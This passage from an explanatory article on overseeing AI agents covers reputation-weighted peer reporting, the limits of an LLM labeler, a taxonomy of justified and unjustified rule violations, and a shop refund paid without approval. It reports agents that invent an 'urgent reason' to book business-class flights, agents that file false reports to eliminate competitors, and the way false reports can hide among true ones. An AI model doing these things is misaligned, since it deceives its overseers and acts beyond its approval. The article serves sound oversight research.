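| Reports are weighted by the reporter's record, then checked | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

In the chatbot market, removing reporters whose reports failed the check did worse than chance, because it also punished good agents for honest mistakes and for the checker's errors. The last arrangement was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and type of bad agent.

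Both weighted arrangements give each reporter a reputation between 0 and 1. The simpler one uses the following formula, where *v* is the number of reports that passed the check and *f* the number that failed:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, just enough for one report to trigger a check. After four valid reports and four false ones, its reputation is still 0.55, so an agent can hide false reports among true ones. The stricter version replaces *f* with *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so that each false report lowers the reputation more than the last. With *k* = 3, the same agent falls to 0.16.

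Both versions can miss violations. One false report lowers a new agent's reputation below 2/3, so its next accusation won't trigger a check unless other agents add their own reports. Neither version checks a violation that nobody reports.

The scores also depend on another language model, which labeled which agents had actually broken a rule. Its labels matched a more expensive judge's for 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations. Some reports counted as false may therefore have been correct, and some agents counted as innocent had probably broken a rule.

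When a shop runs only one agent, there are no rival agents to report its violations, but customers can. Some will say that a refund never arrived when it did, and others won't complain about a real breach. The shop can check refund complaints against its payment records, which are much better evidence than a small model's opinion of the agent's recent behaviour.

### Violations that an agent can justify

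Detection doesn't settle whether an agent deserves a penalty. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an accountable system also has to find out why the agent broke the rule, because breaking it is sometimes right. They distinguish five kinds of violation:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | The agent didn't know that the rule applied | A milder penalty and clearer rules |
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | A penalty and a review of the monitoring |
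| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the violation and waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to change a platform's rule | A penalty and a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car's owner has it speed constantly to show off his wealth | A penalty, with no influence on the rule |

In this design, the monitor first establishes that a violation occurred. The institution then checks whether the agent's reason is relevant, consistent with its account of events, and compatible with the reliable evidence. A valid justification can cancel the penalty, but the violation stays on record. If the agent's claims fail the check, the case counts as direct disobedience.

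Suppose the shop's agent pays the $350 on Tuesday and explains that the refund was due on Wednesday and no supervisor worked until Friday. The shop can confirm both facts from its records. It might waive the penalty and arrange for someone to approve refunds earlier in the week. The tests of VIGIL offer some support for looking for causes outside the agent. Some of the 34 confirmed violations in runs with published skills resulted from missing or conflicting instructions. One set of NVIDIA skills put no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, so an agent kept starting expensive computations.

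The proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues is purely conceptual. It assumes that the institution makes no mistakes, and it gives agents no way to appeal. It also assumes that agents can give reasons for what they did, which is a problem with language models because a model asked to explain a refund can write a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in the decision. Anand and colleagues found agents that invented an "urgent reason" to book business-class flights that the rules reserved for urgent trips. In the reporting experiment, some of the agents trained on bad data wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate competitors, but the researchers warn that others may have had the same aim without writing it down.

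This matters less for a justified exception than for the other kinds. The shop can judge the justification on the evidence, because whether a refund was due on Wednesday doesn't depend on what the model was "thinking". To tell civil disobedience from trolling, the shop would have to know what the agent wanted, and it would have little evidence besides the agent's own words.

The cause still matters for predicting what the agent will do next time. If the agent would have paid without approval even with a supervisor available, waiving the penalty and hiring a Monday supervisor won't fix the problem. The shop could check by rerunning the conversation several times in a test system where a supervisor is available. If the agent still pays without asking, the supervisor's absence probably didn't cause the original violation.
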